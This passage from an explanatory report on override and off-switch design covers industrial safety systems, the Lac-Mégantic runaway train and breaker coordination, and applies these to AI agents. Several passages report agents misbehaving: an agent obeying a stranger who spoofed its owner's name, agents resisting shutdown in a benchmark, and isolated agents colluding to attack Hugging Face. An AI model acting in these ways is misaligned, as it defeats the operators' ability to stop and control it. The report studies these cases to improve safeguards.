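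A switch that disconnected the controller from the network would have kept working after an infection. But disconnecting safety controllers would cut off the live data that plants often want from them. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) recommends a gateway that lets data out but nothing in, along with regular checks on the keys and an alarm whenever one is set to "Program".

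The software also helped protect the plant. Each controller has several processors that check one another, and a mismatch between them triggered the August shutdown. According to the FBI, bugs in the malware caused the mismatch. Nobody was hurt, and the plant went to a safe state, as designed. A more careful attacker might have avoided the mismatch, kept control of the safety system and then disrupted the refinery, with nothing left to shut it down automatically.

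### Switches on phones and laptops

Some physical switches on consumer devices also depend on software. On older iPhones, the phone's software reads the position of the silence switch and mutes the ringer. On many older laptops, the wireless switch sends a signal to the Wi-Fi card, and the card's built-in software turns off the radio. Malware in the operating system may be unable to turn the radio back on, but the switch still depends on the card's software.

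A few products cut the power or the signal directly. The best-known phone of this kind is probably the Librem 5, from the US company Purism. It has three switches on its side. On Apple's recent laptops, closing the lid disconnects the microphone in hardware, so the lid acts as an interlock.

| Control | What it cuts off | What stays on |
|---|---|---|
| Librem 5, mobile network switch | the mobile modem | Wi-Fi, Bluetooth, cameras, microphone |
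| Librem 5, wireless switch | Wi-Fi and Bluetooth | the modem, cameras, microphone |
| Librem 5, camera and microphone switch | cameras and microphone | all the radios |
| Librem 5, all three off | also satellite positioning and motion sensors | processor, screen, storage |
| Closing a recent Apple laptop | the microphone | the camera, which faces the keyboard |
| Sliding cover over a laptop camera | light to the lens | the microphone and the camera's electronics |

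Of the products on sale, these switches come closest to the granular circuit breaker that Schmalzried wants, but an owner has to choose carefully which ones to use. Cutting the microphone does not stop a program from sending recordings it has already made. Cutting the radios does, but the program can keep recording and send everything once the owner reconnects. If the owner switches off only the Wi-Fi, the program can still send data over the mobile network. Switching off all the radios also prevents the owner from using the phone to call for help.

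### Buttons that the automation can move

A plain switch can also show "on" when the computer has turned the device off. In *Bring Buttons Back*, Goedicke, Sirkin and colleagues (2026) propose to solve this with "physically stateful interfaces", which are buttons, switches and knobs that both the person and the automation can move. A light switch would flip by itself when the home's computer turned off the lamp, so its position would always match the light.

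Other designs change how easy a control is to use or notice. A button for connecting a generator to the power grid would be stiff at first and become easier to press as the generator synchronized with the grid. A car's roof button would sink out of reach once the car moved. In a chemical plant nearing its temperature or pressure limits, the system would open the cover over the emergency stop to signal its uncertainty to the operator.

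The motive is sound. The paper cites the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where confusing indicators hid the reactor's condition, and the collision of the destroyer USS *John S. McCain*, whose touchscreens buried the steering and throttle controls in menus. But the motor that informs the operator also lets software act on the control, and how much this matters depends on what the motor can do.

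If a button works just as well when it is down, software that raises it only adds a hint. An emergency-stop cover that software opens when it detects danger is riskier. If the system fails to detect the danger, the cover stays shut, and an operator who has learned to rely on it may take the closed cover as a sign that there is no danger. A button that software can hold down or reset is worse still, because the program can block or undo the stop. Goedicke and colleagues allow for both resistance that a person can overcome with extra force and resistance that prevents the action completely. They leave designers to decide when the person or the automation may override the other.

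Automation should never be able to interfere with an emergency stop. A designer could let a motor move the cover or a coloured marker to inform the operator, but keep the cover easy to open by hand and the motor unconnected to the contacts that cut the power. The stop would then remain independent of the software. This matters much less for a light switch. The proposal is still a concept with early prototypes, and nobody has yet shown that such controls help people intervene faster or more accurately.

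### The off switch as a target

A person has to reach a physical button to press it, but anyone who can steal or forge the right message can trigger a remotely operated off switch. The Triton intruders twice shut down a refinery by accident, and someone with the same access could do it on purpose.

Someone may be able to manipulate an AI agent without a technical attack. Perez recounts a documented case in which a stranger changed his display name to match the owner's and told an agent to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrative privileges, and it did. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (2026) describes a similar weakness in robots run by language models, which false safety messages can halt.

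Passwords and digital signatures help, but they can also exclude the person who needs the switch. In one of Perez's scenarios, an AI agent lets a connected oven overheat when the only person at home is a child without an account. A knob on the oven would solve that. But anyone who can reach a switch can also misuse it. Washington's transit authority at first did not publicise the stop buttons on its escalators because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider was strangled by clothing caught in an escalator.

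Local-only operation also makes it slower to stop many machines. If 10,000 delivery robots had the same dangerous fault, one remote command could stop them all, while technicians who needed ten minutes per robot would spend almost 1,700 working hours. The main attraction of a local switch is that an attacker without remote access would face the same delay.

A physical override can be dangerous to reach. *Terrifying Rescue Robot Comes With Instructions To 'Kill It'* (2026) describes ThreeHalves, a rescue robot more than six feet tall with chainsaw attachments. Its maker, Satyress, says that brakes and pin locks immobilise the robot if its systems fail, and that a person can pierce its air reservoirs to stop it moving. Piercing a reservoir requires no password and no program can reverse it, but someone has to get close to the chainsaws to do it, perhaps during a wildfire.

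A machine can be designed to run only while it receives a continuous "permission" signal from a transmitter in the operator's hand, with a relay that opens when the signal stops. A flat battery or deliberate jamming then stops the machine, and an attacker would have to forge the signal to keep it running. A designer can also allow remote stopping but require someone on site to restart the machine, so that a false stop command causes a delay but does not give the sender control. Some researchers have proposed building off switches into AI chips, which would raise the same question of who can send the command. All these arrangements suit machines for which a needless stop is only a nuisance, such as delivery robots, but not aircraft in flight.

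## Why is cutting the power not always safe?

An aircraft in flight is the extreme case, but many machines on the ground are also dangerous just after someone cuts their power. Motion, heat and pressure remain after the current stops, and the power may have been running a brake or a cooling pump. An override has to bring the machine to its safe state, which can require time, electricity and steps in a particular order.

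### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, the main international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories. *Stop Categories*, from the robot-arm maker Universal Robots, and *Stop Category*, from the sensor manufacturer wenglor, describe them similarly.

| Category | What happens | Power to the motors afterwards | Allowed as an emergency stop |
|---|---|---|---|
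| 0 | The motors lose power at once | Off | Yes |
| 1 | The machine stops under control, then loses power | Off | Yes |
| 2 | The machine stops under control and keeps its power | On | No |

According to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, each joint of a robot arm brakes as fast as it can in a category 0 stop, so the arm may leave its programmed path. In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on the path until it stops. A person standing just beside the path may therefore be safer with category 1. Category 2 suits pauses and changes of operating mode, but it leaves the motors powered, so a fault could set the machine moving again.

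Suppose a saw blade is turning at 3,000 revolutions per minute. If someone cuts the power, it coasts for 60 seconds, but if the motor brakes it under power, it stops in 3. If the blade slows steadily in both cases, it makes 1,500 turns while coasting and 75 under braking. Someone with a sleeve caught in the machine would therefore face twenty times as many turns if the power were cut at once. Schneider Electric's *Definitions*, part of a manual for motor drives, warns people to stay out of the machine's reach until it has finished coasting.

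Braking under power depends on the motor's drive, which usually contains software. A hardwired timer limits the damage if the drive fails. The emergency stop signals the drive to brake and starts the timer, which cuts the power after, say, 4 seconds, whether or not the drive has braked. If the drive instead keeps the blade at full speed, the blade makes 200 turns before the cut and 1,500 after it. Compared with cutting the power immediately, the delay adds 13% to the number of turns when the drive fails and reduces it by 95% when the drive works. A brake that a spring applies and electricity holds off makes the delay unnecessary, since cutting the power then stops the blade quickly.

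### What an emergency stop has to do

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard for emergency stops (ISO 13850), does not simply require a power cut. The stop must be available at all times, override every other function, and stay in force until a person resets it by hand. Resetting it must not restart the machine. The separate standard for the buttons themselves, which the IEC (2026) has just revised, covers only buttons that latch when pressed.

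The stop must also end hazardous motion "without creating additional hazards". A designer may choose a gentler deceleration or a fixed shutdown sequence, and may have to keep some parts running. For example, a magnetic chuck grips a workpiece while a machine spins it, and the workpiece could fly off if the chuck lost power. The stop also must not interfere with fire suppression or the release of trapped people.

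ISO also requires that a person not have to consider the effects before pressing the button. Someone who sees a colleague's hand in a press has no time to do so, so the designer has to work out the effects in advance. That is feasible for a press, which does much the same thing all day. It would be much harder for an AI-run power grid or hospital, where the effects of a stop can change from hour to hour. The standard exempts machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk, and it allows an emergency stop only as an addition to guards and other safeguards.

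### Bringing down a chemical plant

In a process plant, an abrupt stop can cause the accident it was meant to prevent. In some tanks, two chemicals react and give off heat while a pump circulates cooling water and a stirrer keeps the mixture even. Cutting all the power stops the pump and the stirrer, but the chemicals go on reacting. The mixture warms up, which speeds up the reaction and makes it give off heat even faster. By a common rule of thumb, reactions double in speed with every 10 °C rise, so a mixture 30 °C too hot would give off heat about eight times as fast. This cycle of heating, which engineers call a runaway reaction, can burst the tank or force toxic gas out through the relief valves.

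To shut this tank down safely, operators first close the feed valves to keep more chemicals from entering. They continue cooling and stirring until the reaction has died down, and only then stop the pumps. Perez calls this a sequenced shutdown and points out that US law takes account of it. Even when a federal court halts work because of imminent danger, the order must allow people to stop operations "in a safe and orderly manner".

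A safety instrumented system, made up of sensors, a logic unit and shutdown valves, often carries out the urgent steps. When a temperature or pressure crosses a set limit, the system moves the plant to a safe state defined by its designers. The Triton intruders attacked Triconex controllers, which were logic units of this kind. Operators responding to alarms normally get the first chance to correct a problem. If both they and the automatic shutdown fail, relief valves and physical containment remain.

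Engineers usually design these systems to "de-energise to trip", which means that losing power triggers the shutdown. On the feed pipe, an electrically controlled supply of compressed air holds the valve open against a spring. When the current stops, the air escapes and the spring closes the valve. On the cooling pipe, the spring opens the valve instead. A severed cable, a blackout and a deliberate trip all leave the valves in the same positions. Salem's undervoltage coils worked on this principle, while its shunt coils needed current to act.

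The principle is common practice, Perez notes, but the industry's standard does not require it, and it has drawbacks. A loose wire can shut down a plant that is working normally, so engineers often design sprinkler-type fire systems to need power to activate, which keeps a power failure from flooding the building. A spring can move a valve without power but cannot run a pump, so a tank that needs forced cooling also needs backup power or an elevated water supply. Cutting the power to such a plant is safe only if someone has already decided which way every valve should move and what must keep running.

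The system also responds only to the conditions its designers chose, and people must handle all others. At DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, alarms showed high pressure in the pipework. Perez recounts that the operators blamed a familiar problem with condensed water in the vent pipes. The real cause was liquid methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers.

### Lac-Mégantic

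On the evening of July 5, 2013, an engineer working alone parked a train for the night at Nantes, Quebec, on a slope 7.2 miles from the town of Lac-Mégantic. The train had five locomotives and 72 tank cars carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054* reconstructs what happened next, largely from the lead locomotive's event recorder.

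The train had three sets of brakes. The hand brakes are mechanical and hold without power once someone has tightened the wheel on a car. The automatic air brakes act on every car and come on when pressure drops in a pipe running the length of the train, much like a system that de-energises to trip. The independent air brakes act only on the locomotives and need air pressure to press the brake shoes against the wheels. A compressor on a running locomotive replaces the air that leaks out, so the independent brakes hold only while an engine runs.

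The engineer set seven hand brakes, released the automatic air brakes and left the independent air brakes on. Railway rules required the hand brakes to hold the train alone, and required the crew to test this with the air brakes off. The train stayed put when he tested them, but the independent brakes were still on, so the test did not show whether the hand brakes could hold it alone. The company required at least nine hand brakes, but the train needed at least 17 and possibly 26, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Lac-Mégantic runaway train and derailment investigation summary*. He shut down four locomotives and left the lead one running, although it was smoking heavily after a poor repair the previous year. He and a traffic controller agreed to deal with the smoking engine in the morning.

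At 11:40 p.m. someone reported a fire on the train. Firefighters used the emergency fuel cut-off to stop the engine, which put out the fire, and switched off the electrical breakers in the cab to remove a possible ignition source. Both steps followed railway instructions. The company sent a track foreman, who had no background in operating locomotives. He and the firefighters discussed the train with a traffic controller and then left, and nobody started another engine.

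The investigators' figures for braking force show what the shutdown changed.

| Force in pounds | At shutdown, 11:58 p.m. | When the train moved, 12:58 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Seven hand brakes | 48,600 | 48,600 |
| Independent air brakes | 215,500 | 97,400 |
| Total | 264,100 | 146,000 |
| Needed to hold the train | 146,700 | 146,700 |

Two automatic protections might still have stopped it. The automatic brakes respond to a drop in pressure, but the pipe was losing only about one pound per square inch per minute, too slowly to trigger them. In a later test on a single car, investigators let the pressure fall by 80 pounds per square inch over 75 minutes, and the brakes never came on. The locomotive also had a vigilance device, which applies the brakes if the engineer stops responding. Such a device usually also applies them when it loses power, but this one was wired straight to the battery,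 so it stayed on when the firefighters opened the breakers. No regulation required that opening the breakers apply the brakes, and it failed to do so on five of the eight company locomotives that the Transportation Safety Board of Canada tested.

The train reached 65 mph and derailed near the centre of Lac-Mégantic at about 1:15 a.m. About 6 million litres of oil spilled and caught fire, and 47 people died. The locomotives kept going, split into two groups and stopped on a rise beyond the town. An hour and a half later, with no air left in its brakes, the front group rolled back downhill and hit the rear group.

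The Transportation Safety Board of Canada concluded that the firefighters had to shut the engine down. It listed 18 causes and contributing factors, including weak training and regulatory oversight, so it would be unfair to blame the disaster on the fuel cut-off. The same shutdown would have been harmless if enough hand brakes had been applied. But the engine was powering part of the brakes, and nothing about the cut-off showed this to the people using it. The board asked railways for additional physical defences against runaways and described one, a clamp that joins the rail to the locomotive's brake hose. If the train starts to move, the hose comes off, the pressure drops suddenly and the emergency brakes apply. Canada's transport department banned railways from leaving locomotives unattended on main track when coupled to loaded tank cars of dangerous goods.

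### Robots that fall over

A robot arm bolted to the floor stays upright when it loses power. A two-legged robot stands only because its motors constantly correct its balance, so cutting the power makes it fall. If it toppled rigidly, like a uniform pole, its head would hit the floor at a speed of √(3gL), where g is gravitational acceleration and L is the robot's height. For a robot 1.7 metres tall, that is about 7 metres per second, or 25 km/h. A real robot's joints would probably give way, so it would crumple in a direction that is hard to predict.

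A category 1 stop would let the robot kneel or sit down before it loses power. This is gentler, but kneeling requires working balance software, and a fault in that software may be the reason someone pressed the button. A hardwired timer could still cut the power after a few seconds, but a robot that had failed to kneel would then fall. Locking the joints would help only if the robot's weight were over its feet. A category 2 stop would keep the robot standing, but the standards do not accept it as an emergency stop. Until designers solve this, keeping people farther away than the robot can fall is probably the most dependable protection.

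Safety standards do not yet fully cover self-balancing robots. IEEE (2025), the engineers' professional association, reported that most robot standards assume machines that are fixed in place or stable when they stand still. The proposal for a new standard, which the British standards body BSI published, explains that the rules for driverless industrial trucks exclude self-balancing robots, while those for industrial robots do not cover the risks of moving around. It adds that workplaces already use self-balancing robots.

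The new standard, ISO 25785-1, had reached the committee-draft stage by June 2026. ISO's *Robotics* defines the machines the standard covers as those that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* by Novanta, a company in the working group, so publication is likely around mid-2028. Work on a European counterpart began in January 2026, according to the German standards body DIN. The draft covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it doesn't apply to a humanoid robot in a home, where a child or an elderly person could be standing next to it.

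### From one machine to a network

Perez distinguishes four paradigms of stopping: simple, sequenced, networked and agentic. For each, he considers what people can stop, who may stop it, what evidence justifies stopping and whose knowledge counts. An escalator is his simple case, because the danger is visible, anyone may press the button and stopping is usually safe. A process plant has to be shut down in the correct order, which requires trained operators.

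On a railway, stopping safely also requires coordination between trains. Signals normally admit one train at a time into each stretch of line, but a train that stops unexpectedly can still endanger the one behind it. The Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book, which Perez consulted, ordered the guard of a stalled train to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, placing small explosive charges on the rail as he went. A driver who ran over one had to stop, then go on cautiously. If he received no further signal, he had to treat its absence as a danger signal, meaning "stop". The rule applied the logic of de-energise to trip to people.

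Today a crew can clip a wire across the two rails. The signalling system detects trains by passing a current through the rails, and the wire makes the section register as occupied. The signals behind it then turn to danger, which stops following trains without anyone having to reach their drivers. This is an override at the sensor, where intervention was least useful for the water pump. It works on the railway because engineers designed the signals to default to danger when the sensor's current changes.

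On current trains, the effect of a passenger alarm depends on where the train is. At a platform, it applies the brakes. Between stations, it alerts the driver, who can continue to the next platform, where people can get out safely. This is sensible, but passengers may not know about it. At Holland Park on the London Underground in 2013, smoke filled a carriage and passengers pulled the alarm. They saw no response and could not open the doors, and about thirteen climbed out onto the track. In a similar evacuation at Clapham Common in 2023, around 100 of an estimated 500 passengers got out of the train. Perez concludes that the alarm worked as designed at both stations, but nobody told the passengers that anyone had received it.

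The same care applies when a regulator stops a whole fleet. When the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes, it allowed aircraft already in the air to complete their "soonest planned landing".

Perez's fourth paradigm, agentic AI, combines these difficulties. An AI agent may work through models, tools and cloud services that belong to different companies, and each company can stop only its own part. By the time someone halts the agent, it may have scheduled tasks and sent instructions that other systems will carry out. To stop it cleanly, operators have to find and cancel each of them. In one of Perez's hypothetical cases, an agent diverts electricity from the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent does not restart the plants. They take days to recover, and the population has no other supply in the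 meantime.

Perez thinks the main difference from earlier machines is that an agent may also resist being stopped. There is good evidence that this can happen, but it is less clear how often it would in ordinary use. He cites a benchmark of realistic, harmless scenarios in which resisting shutdown was among the rarer kinds of misbehaviour, at about 16%. Unfinished work is a problem even when an agent cooperates fully, because it may have sent an order to another plant a minute before someone stopped it.

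## How much should an override stop?

When a wire in one room of a building short-circuits, the excess current flows through every breaker between that room and the street. In an example from Electrical Contractor, a trade magazine, it passes through a 70-ampere device on the branch circuit, a 225-ampere device on the feeder above it and the building's main breaker. Any of the three could end the danger by opening. Under what engineers call selective coordination, only the 70-ampere device should open, because opening the main breaker would black out the whole building for one bad circuit.

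Engineers coordinate breakers mostly through timing. They know how long each breaker takes to open at a given current, and they choose breakers so that the one nearest the fault clears it before the next one up reaches the point where it must open. Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Following selective coordination best practices* recommends a gap of 0.3 to 0.4 seconds between older electromechanical relays. With three in a row, the top one has to wait 0.6 to 0.8 seconds longer than the bottom one.

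That wait can be dangerous. Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Circuit coordination* models a plant where a fault on one feeder could trip the incoming breaker and cut off critical equipment. The incoming breaker originally cleared a fault in 0.05 seconds, and an electrical arc at the panel would expose a worker to about 2.4 calories of heat per square centimetre. Delaying the incoming breaker to let the feeder breaker open first raised the clearing time to 0.33 seconds and the heat to about 16 calories per square centimetre. About 1.2 is enough to cause a second-degree burn on bare skin.

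A third arrangement avoids most of this trade-off. When current surges through the feeder breaker, that breaker signals the incoming one to wait. If the fault is above the feeder breaker, no signal arrives and the incoming breaker opens at once. This arrangement needs electronic breakers and a working signal between them. If the signal fails, more equipment loses power than necessary, but the plant is still protected.

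Selective coordination costs more, so the US National Electrical Code requires it only where a loss of power could endanger people. The requirement began with lifts in 1993 and expanded to emergency systems and health care facilities in 2005.

### What a local stop depends on

Opening one breaker is enough to cut power to a faulty room because the building's wiring branches like a tree, so current can reach the room by only one cable. Engineers also calculate the largest current a fault could draw. Two breakers that coordinate up to 15,000 amperes are sufficient if the supply can't deliver more than that. A local stop therefore works only when the boundaries are known and the fault stays within them.

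Even buildings don't always meet these conditions. If the wrong breaker on the normal supply opens first, an automatic switch may connect the emergency generator to the same fault, and the fault can bring down the emergency system too.

AI systems can violate both conditions more easily. During the July 2026 test, OpenAI meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another. According to Perez, the agents found a way to exchange messages, and 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Early reports had described a single agent, so anyone who relied on them and cut off only one would have left hundreds running.

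Sometimes a partial stop is impossible because nobody has built a way to separate what should stop from what should continue. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its most capable models. Perez recounts that the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. It restored access in stages and made the public model available worldwide again on July 1.

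### Ways to stop less than everything

Bounded interventions take several forms, and each can fail in its own way.

| Form | Example | What keeps running | When it isn't enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap force or speed | A limiter restricts the current to a robot arm's motors | The arm, with less force | A gentle push can still do harm |
| Cut a network link | A nurse unplugs an infusion pump's network cable | The pump, at its last setting | The setting was already wrong |
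| Isolate a subsystem | A technician closes the valves around a contaminated pipe | The rest of the water supply | The contamination has already passed the valves |
| Switch to a simple controller | Traffic lights change to a fixed timetable | The lights, less efficiently | The timetable doesn't suit the traffic |
| Hand over to a person | A driver steers through roadworks | The car | The driver isn't ready |

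*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda from a conference of more than 100 participants, describes "override protocols" that replace a harmful system or output with a safe one. It calls these a final failsafe and identifies balancing safety against efficiency as the main difficulty. It also notes open questions about how to isolate compromised parts while critical functions continue. Even a full shutdown may be partly a handover, because an off switch may have to pass a task such as driving to another system.

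A cap on force or speed is the easiest of these to make independent of software. The limiter restricts what the motor can do, whatever command the software issues. Halving a machine's top speed cuts the energy of a collision to a quarter, since kinetic energy grows with the square of speed.

*Hardware-Enforced Semantic Coordination for Safety-Critical Real-Time Autonomous Systems* (Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi, 2026) puts such limits in the lowest of three layers. AI software in the top layer makes plans. A chip with configurable circuits in the middle layer checks that commands have the right timing and authorisation. In the bottom layer, "analog or embedded" devices near the actuators limit thrust, clamp movement and provide an emergency override. The same researchers' earlier paper, *Guarded Swarms* (2026), proposes analog channels that could veto an unsafe command within microseconds,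 whatever state the software is in. If a safeguard makes one robot in a swarm abort, the others carry on with their tasks.

Both papers propose designs without measuring how well they work. *Guarded Swarms* includes a case study with two robots but leaves empirical validation to future work, so the microsecond figure comes from the design rather than from tests. The designs differ in how independent they are. An analog limiter has no code to alter, but an embedded device may run a program, and anyone who can reload the configurable chip can change its rules. Letting the other robots continue makes sense if they work separately, but probably not if they are carrying a load together. Borghoff and colleagues leave open how the rest of a swarm should respond when one member aborts.

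### Switching to a simpler controller

Researchers have done more to test the fourth form in the table. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a common arrangement with two controllers and a monitor. One controller performs well but has no safety guarantee, as is usual for machine-learning systems. The other is simple and may do little more than stop the machine. The monitor switches to the simple controller when the situation becomes risky.

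The switch has to happen while the simple controller can still recover. A robot moving towards a wall at speed v, with brakes that slow it at a constant rate a, needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. If it brakes at 2 metres per second squared, it needs 1 metre to stop from 2 metres per second and 4 metres to stop from 4 metres per second. A monitor that always switched 2 metres from the wall would switch earlier than necessary at the lower speed and too late at the higher one. Engineers use the term "region of attraction" for the set of situations from which a controller can recover.

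In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) present a method that calculates this region while the robot is running and chooses among several safe controllers. This gives the less trusted controller more freedom than a single cautious boundary would. They tested the method in two kinds of simulation and on a physical robot following a path. The robot stayed safe when they introduced faults, and the method protected it from the errors of a controller trained to imitate examples. These results are evidence that the method works, though following a path is much simpler than running a hospital or a power grid.

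The protection in such systems normally depends on a monitoring program. A selector switch that physically connects the motor to a separate, simple controller would give a person the same option without relying on that program. The person would still have to use the switch in time. At 4 metres per second, a one-second delay doubles the distance the robot needs to 8 metres.

### A pause that ends by itself

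*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) distinguishes intervention from an emergency stop. Herrmann's example is the brake assistant in trucks, which sometimes brakes unnecessarily when a car joins the motorway just in front. Some drivers switch the assistant off to avoid this and then forget to switch it back on. Herrmann proposes a button that suspends the assistant for a preset time, after which it turns back on and signals that it is active again.

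He argues that people tend to avoid emergency stops because stopping is disruptive and restarting takes time. Instead, they let a doubtful process continue or find a way around it. A less disruptive, temporary intervention gives them another option.

Herrmann ranks interventions into six levels by the mental effort they require. Pausing an automatic parking system while a group of children passes is at the lowest level. Delaying several appliances in a smart home until the sun comes out is at the highest, because the user has to consider how one change affects the others. He derived the levels from a theory of how people plan their actions and did not test them. He found only isolated examples of such controls, such as the "party" setting on a heating system, and no complete interface that researchers could study.

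The automatic return works well when the automation is working properly but does the wrong thing for the situation, as with the brake assistant. It is a poor choice when the automation is faulty, because the fault returns when the time runs out. Herrmann also allows for a system that ends an intervention early if it classifies the intervention as dangerous. This could help a driver who has misjudged the road, but it also lets the software override the person. An emergency stop, by contrast, stays in effect until a person resets it.

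Gruetzemacher (2026) makes a similar distinction for AI in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*. For accidents, such as several AI systems reacting to one another too quickly, he recommends automatic breakers that people can reset soon afterwards. For a system working against its operators, he recommends escalating measures that stay in place until someone has verified that the threat is gone. The distinction makes sense, but an operator may not know at first which kind of incident it is, and the paper doesn't cover detection or verification. Keeping the first cut in place until someone has investigated seems the safer default where the cut itself does little harm.

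### Right-to-Override

A partial stop requires a decision about what should run instead. *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (Mushkani, 2025) proposes making that decision in advance for three city services. An engineer on duty could pause an algorithm for up to four hours in an immediate emergency. A designated city official could pause it for up to 72 hours if the service became unfair, inaccessible or poor, and a civic board could pause it for up to 30 days if the problem persisted. Whoever paused the algorithm would have to switch to a fallback that the city had already tested.

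| Service | Fallback | Effect in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Power during a shortage | Rotate the cuts fairly, spare clinics and lifts, and plan supply without machine learning | Customers with medical or accessibility needs bore 19% of the cuts instead of 65%, with the same total |
| Heating in a community centre | Keep occupied rooms at 20–24 °C and well ventilated | Older visitors avoided two hours of discomfort, for 1.1% more energy |
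| Traffic lights | Use fixed timings, with a pedestrian phase in every cycle and priority for buses | The median pedestrian wait fell from 90 to 56 seconds, and the mean vehicle delay rose from 48 to 54 |

The simulations used synthetic data, and Mushkani does not present them as forecasts for a real city. The electricity result also follows largely from the set-up, because the original controller put customers with special needs at a disadvantage and the fallback had a rule that limited this. These customers used only about a quarter of the electricity in the model, so 65% of the cuts was far more than their share. The simulation shows that a fairer rule need not increase the total cut, but it doesn't show that officials would use the override well or that the fallback would work during a real shortage.

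The proposal doesn't require a physical path. Its thresholds and fallbacks are in a configuration file, and software switches to the fallback. If the city distrusts that software, it needs a separate way to start the fallback, such as a switch in the traffic-signal cabinet that connects a fixed timer. The proposal's main contribution to override design is the requirement to choose and test the fallback before anyone needs it.

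### Narrow and broad kill switches

For AI models, Feldgoise and colleagues describe possible interventions at several levels, from chips and buildings to networks and software. At each level the action can be narrow or broad. For example, an operator can disconnect one chip or a whole data centre, or block one network address or the connections between many. The organisation that controls a switch may not have developed the AI, so whoever orders a stop needs to know which organisation to contact.

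They advise policymakers to ask which intervention, or combination of interventions, would halt the incident with the least disruption. For a customer who is misusing a commercial model, that might mean blocking an address or closing access to the model. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its developer's knowledge may require several broader measures at once. The intervention must still be broad enough to work, since blocking one address is no use if the agent can switch to another. They also ask how anyone will verify that the intervention worked, which matters more for a narrow stop because activity may continue elsewhere.

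To apply this rule, operators need to know how well each option works. *AGENTSAFE* (2025), a proposed framework for governing AI agents, offers containment measures of increasing severity instead of a choice between letting an agent run and shutting it down. It would set targets for maximum time to halt, probability of success and conditions for recovery. Operators could use such figures to compare a narrow stop with a broad one.

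### An illustrative decision

Suppose an operator sees signs of trouble in an AI-run plant, and the possible harm is $10 million. Opening a local breaker costs $10,000 in lost work and averts 70% of the harm. A full shutdown costs $500,000 and averts 99%. If p is the chance that the harm will occur when nobody acts, the expected cost of each choice is:

- do nothing: $10,000,000 × p
- open the local breaker: $10,000 + $3,000,000 × p
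- shut everything down: $500,000 + $100,000 × p

| Chance of harm | Do nothing | Local breaker | Full shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $10,000 | $13,000 | $500,100 |
| 1% | $100,000 | $40,000 | $501,000 |
| 10% | $1,000,000 | $310,000 | $510,000 |
| 30% | $3,000,000 | $910,000 | $530,000 |

The local breaker is worth opening once the chance of harm exceeds about 0.14%. Full shutdown becomes the better choice only above about 17%. Without a local breaker, the operator should shut the plant down only above about 5%. The local breaker therefore makes the most difference between 0.14% and 5%, where the best choice without it is to leave the plant running. Early warnings often fall in this range because most of them turn out to be false.

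The answer depends heavily on the 70%. If the fault can spread and the local breaker averts only 20% of the harm, full shutdown is better above about 6%. The size of the harm matters even more. With the original percentages and a possible harm of $1 billion, full shutdown is better above about 0.17%. These calculations treat every dollar alike, which is hard to defend when the harm includes deaths.

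Sometimes the operator can try the local breaker first. Suppose the harm is certain unless someone acts, and the breaker stops it completely in 70% of cases and does nothing in the rest. Trying the breaker and shutting down only if it fails has an expected cost of $190,000, compared with $600,000 for shutting down immediately. This works only if the operator can tell that the breaker has failed while there is still time to shut down. If the system resists being overridden, the first attempt might also warn it.

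### The case against finer control

Every additional breaker needs its own wiring, testing and labelling. If cutting off one function requires three switches, and each has the 0.4% failure rate calculated earlier for switches tested yearly, the chance that at least one fails is about 1.2%. Replacing one main switch with twenty local ones also requires twenty tests instead of one, and a busy plant may skip some of them.

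More options also make it harder to choose. Unlike someone at an emergency stop, a person facing twenty breakers has to work out where the fault is and what each breaker controls. In the example above, the operator would also need to estimate the chance of harm and how much of it the local breaker would avert. Designers can make some of these decisions in advance by connecting one lever to a tested combination of cuts. This simplifies the control panel, but the combination may not suit an unexpected fault.

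The most serious objection to a narrow stop is that the activity may continue by another route. An AI agent that loses one payment service may use a second one just to finish its task. Gruetzemacher warns that a capable hostile system might have spread to consumer devices, so cutting off the data centres known to authorities would miss part of it. He also describes dormant copies that could restart once people lifted the restrictions. That scenario is speculative, but an ordinary agent needs only access to several services to continue after one is cut off. If the activity does continue, a narrow stop can do harm by giving people false confidence.

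### When a full stop is the better design

A full stop suits machines that can be stopped safely and with little loss, such as a factory press. It's the better choice when there is no time to locate the fault, or when the functions share so much hardware that nobody can separate them. In these cases, a local control would add a decision without reducing the harm much. If the possible harm is very large and nobody knows how far the fault has spread, a full stop may be justified even when that harm is unlikely.

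Gruetzemacher considers automatic breakers generally unsuitable for shutting down power or production across a wide area, because a false alarm would itself cause a catastrophe. He would leave the decision to order such a shutdown to the highest political authority.

He also wants a breaker to disconnect by default if it has been compromised. That is a good rule for an AI agent's network link but dangerous for a chemical plant's cooling pump. The designer has to choose the default for each connection separately, even when a single lever operates them all.

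Many systems need both kinds of control. A household electrical panel has a breaker for each circuit and a main switch that works even if every other breaker has jammed. An AI-run plant could likewise have local controls for the faults its designers expect, and a full stop that works independently of the local controls and shuts equipment down in sequence where necessary.

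## Do people use an override in time?

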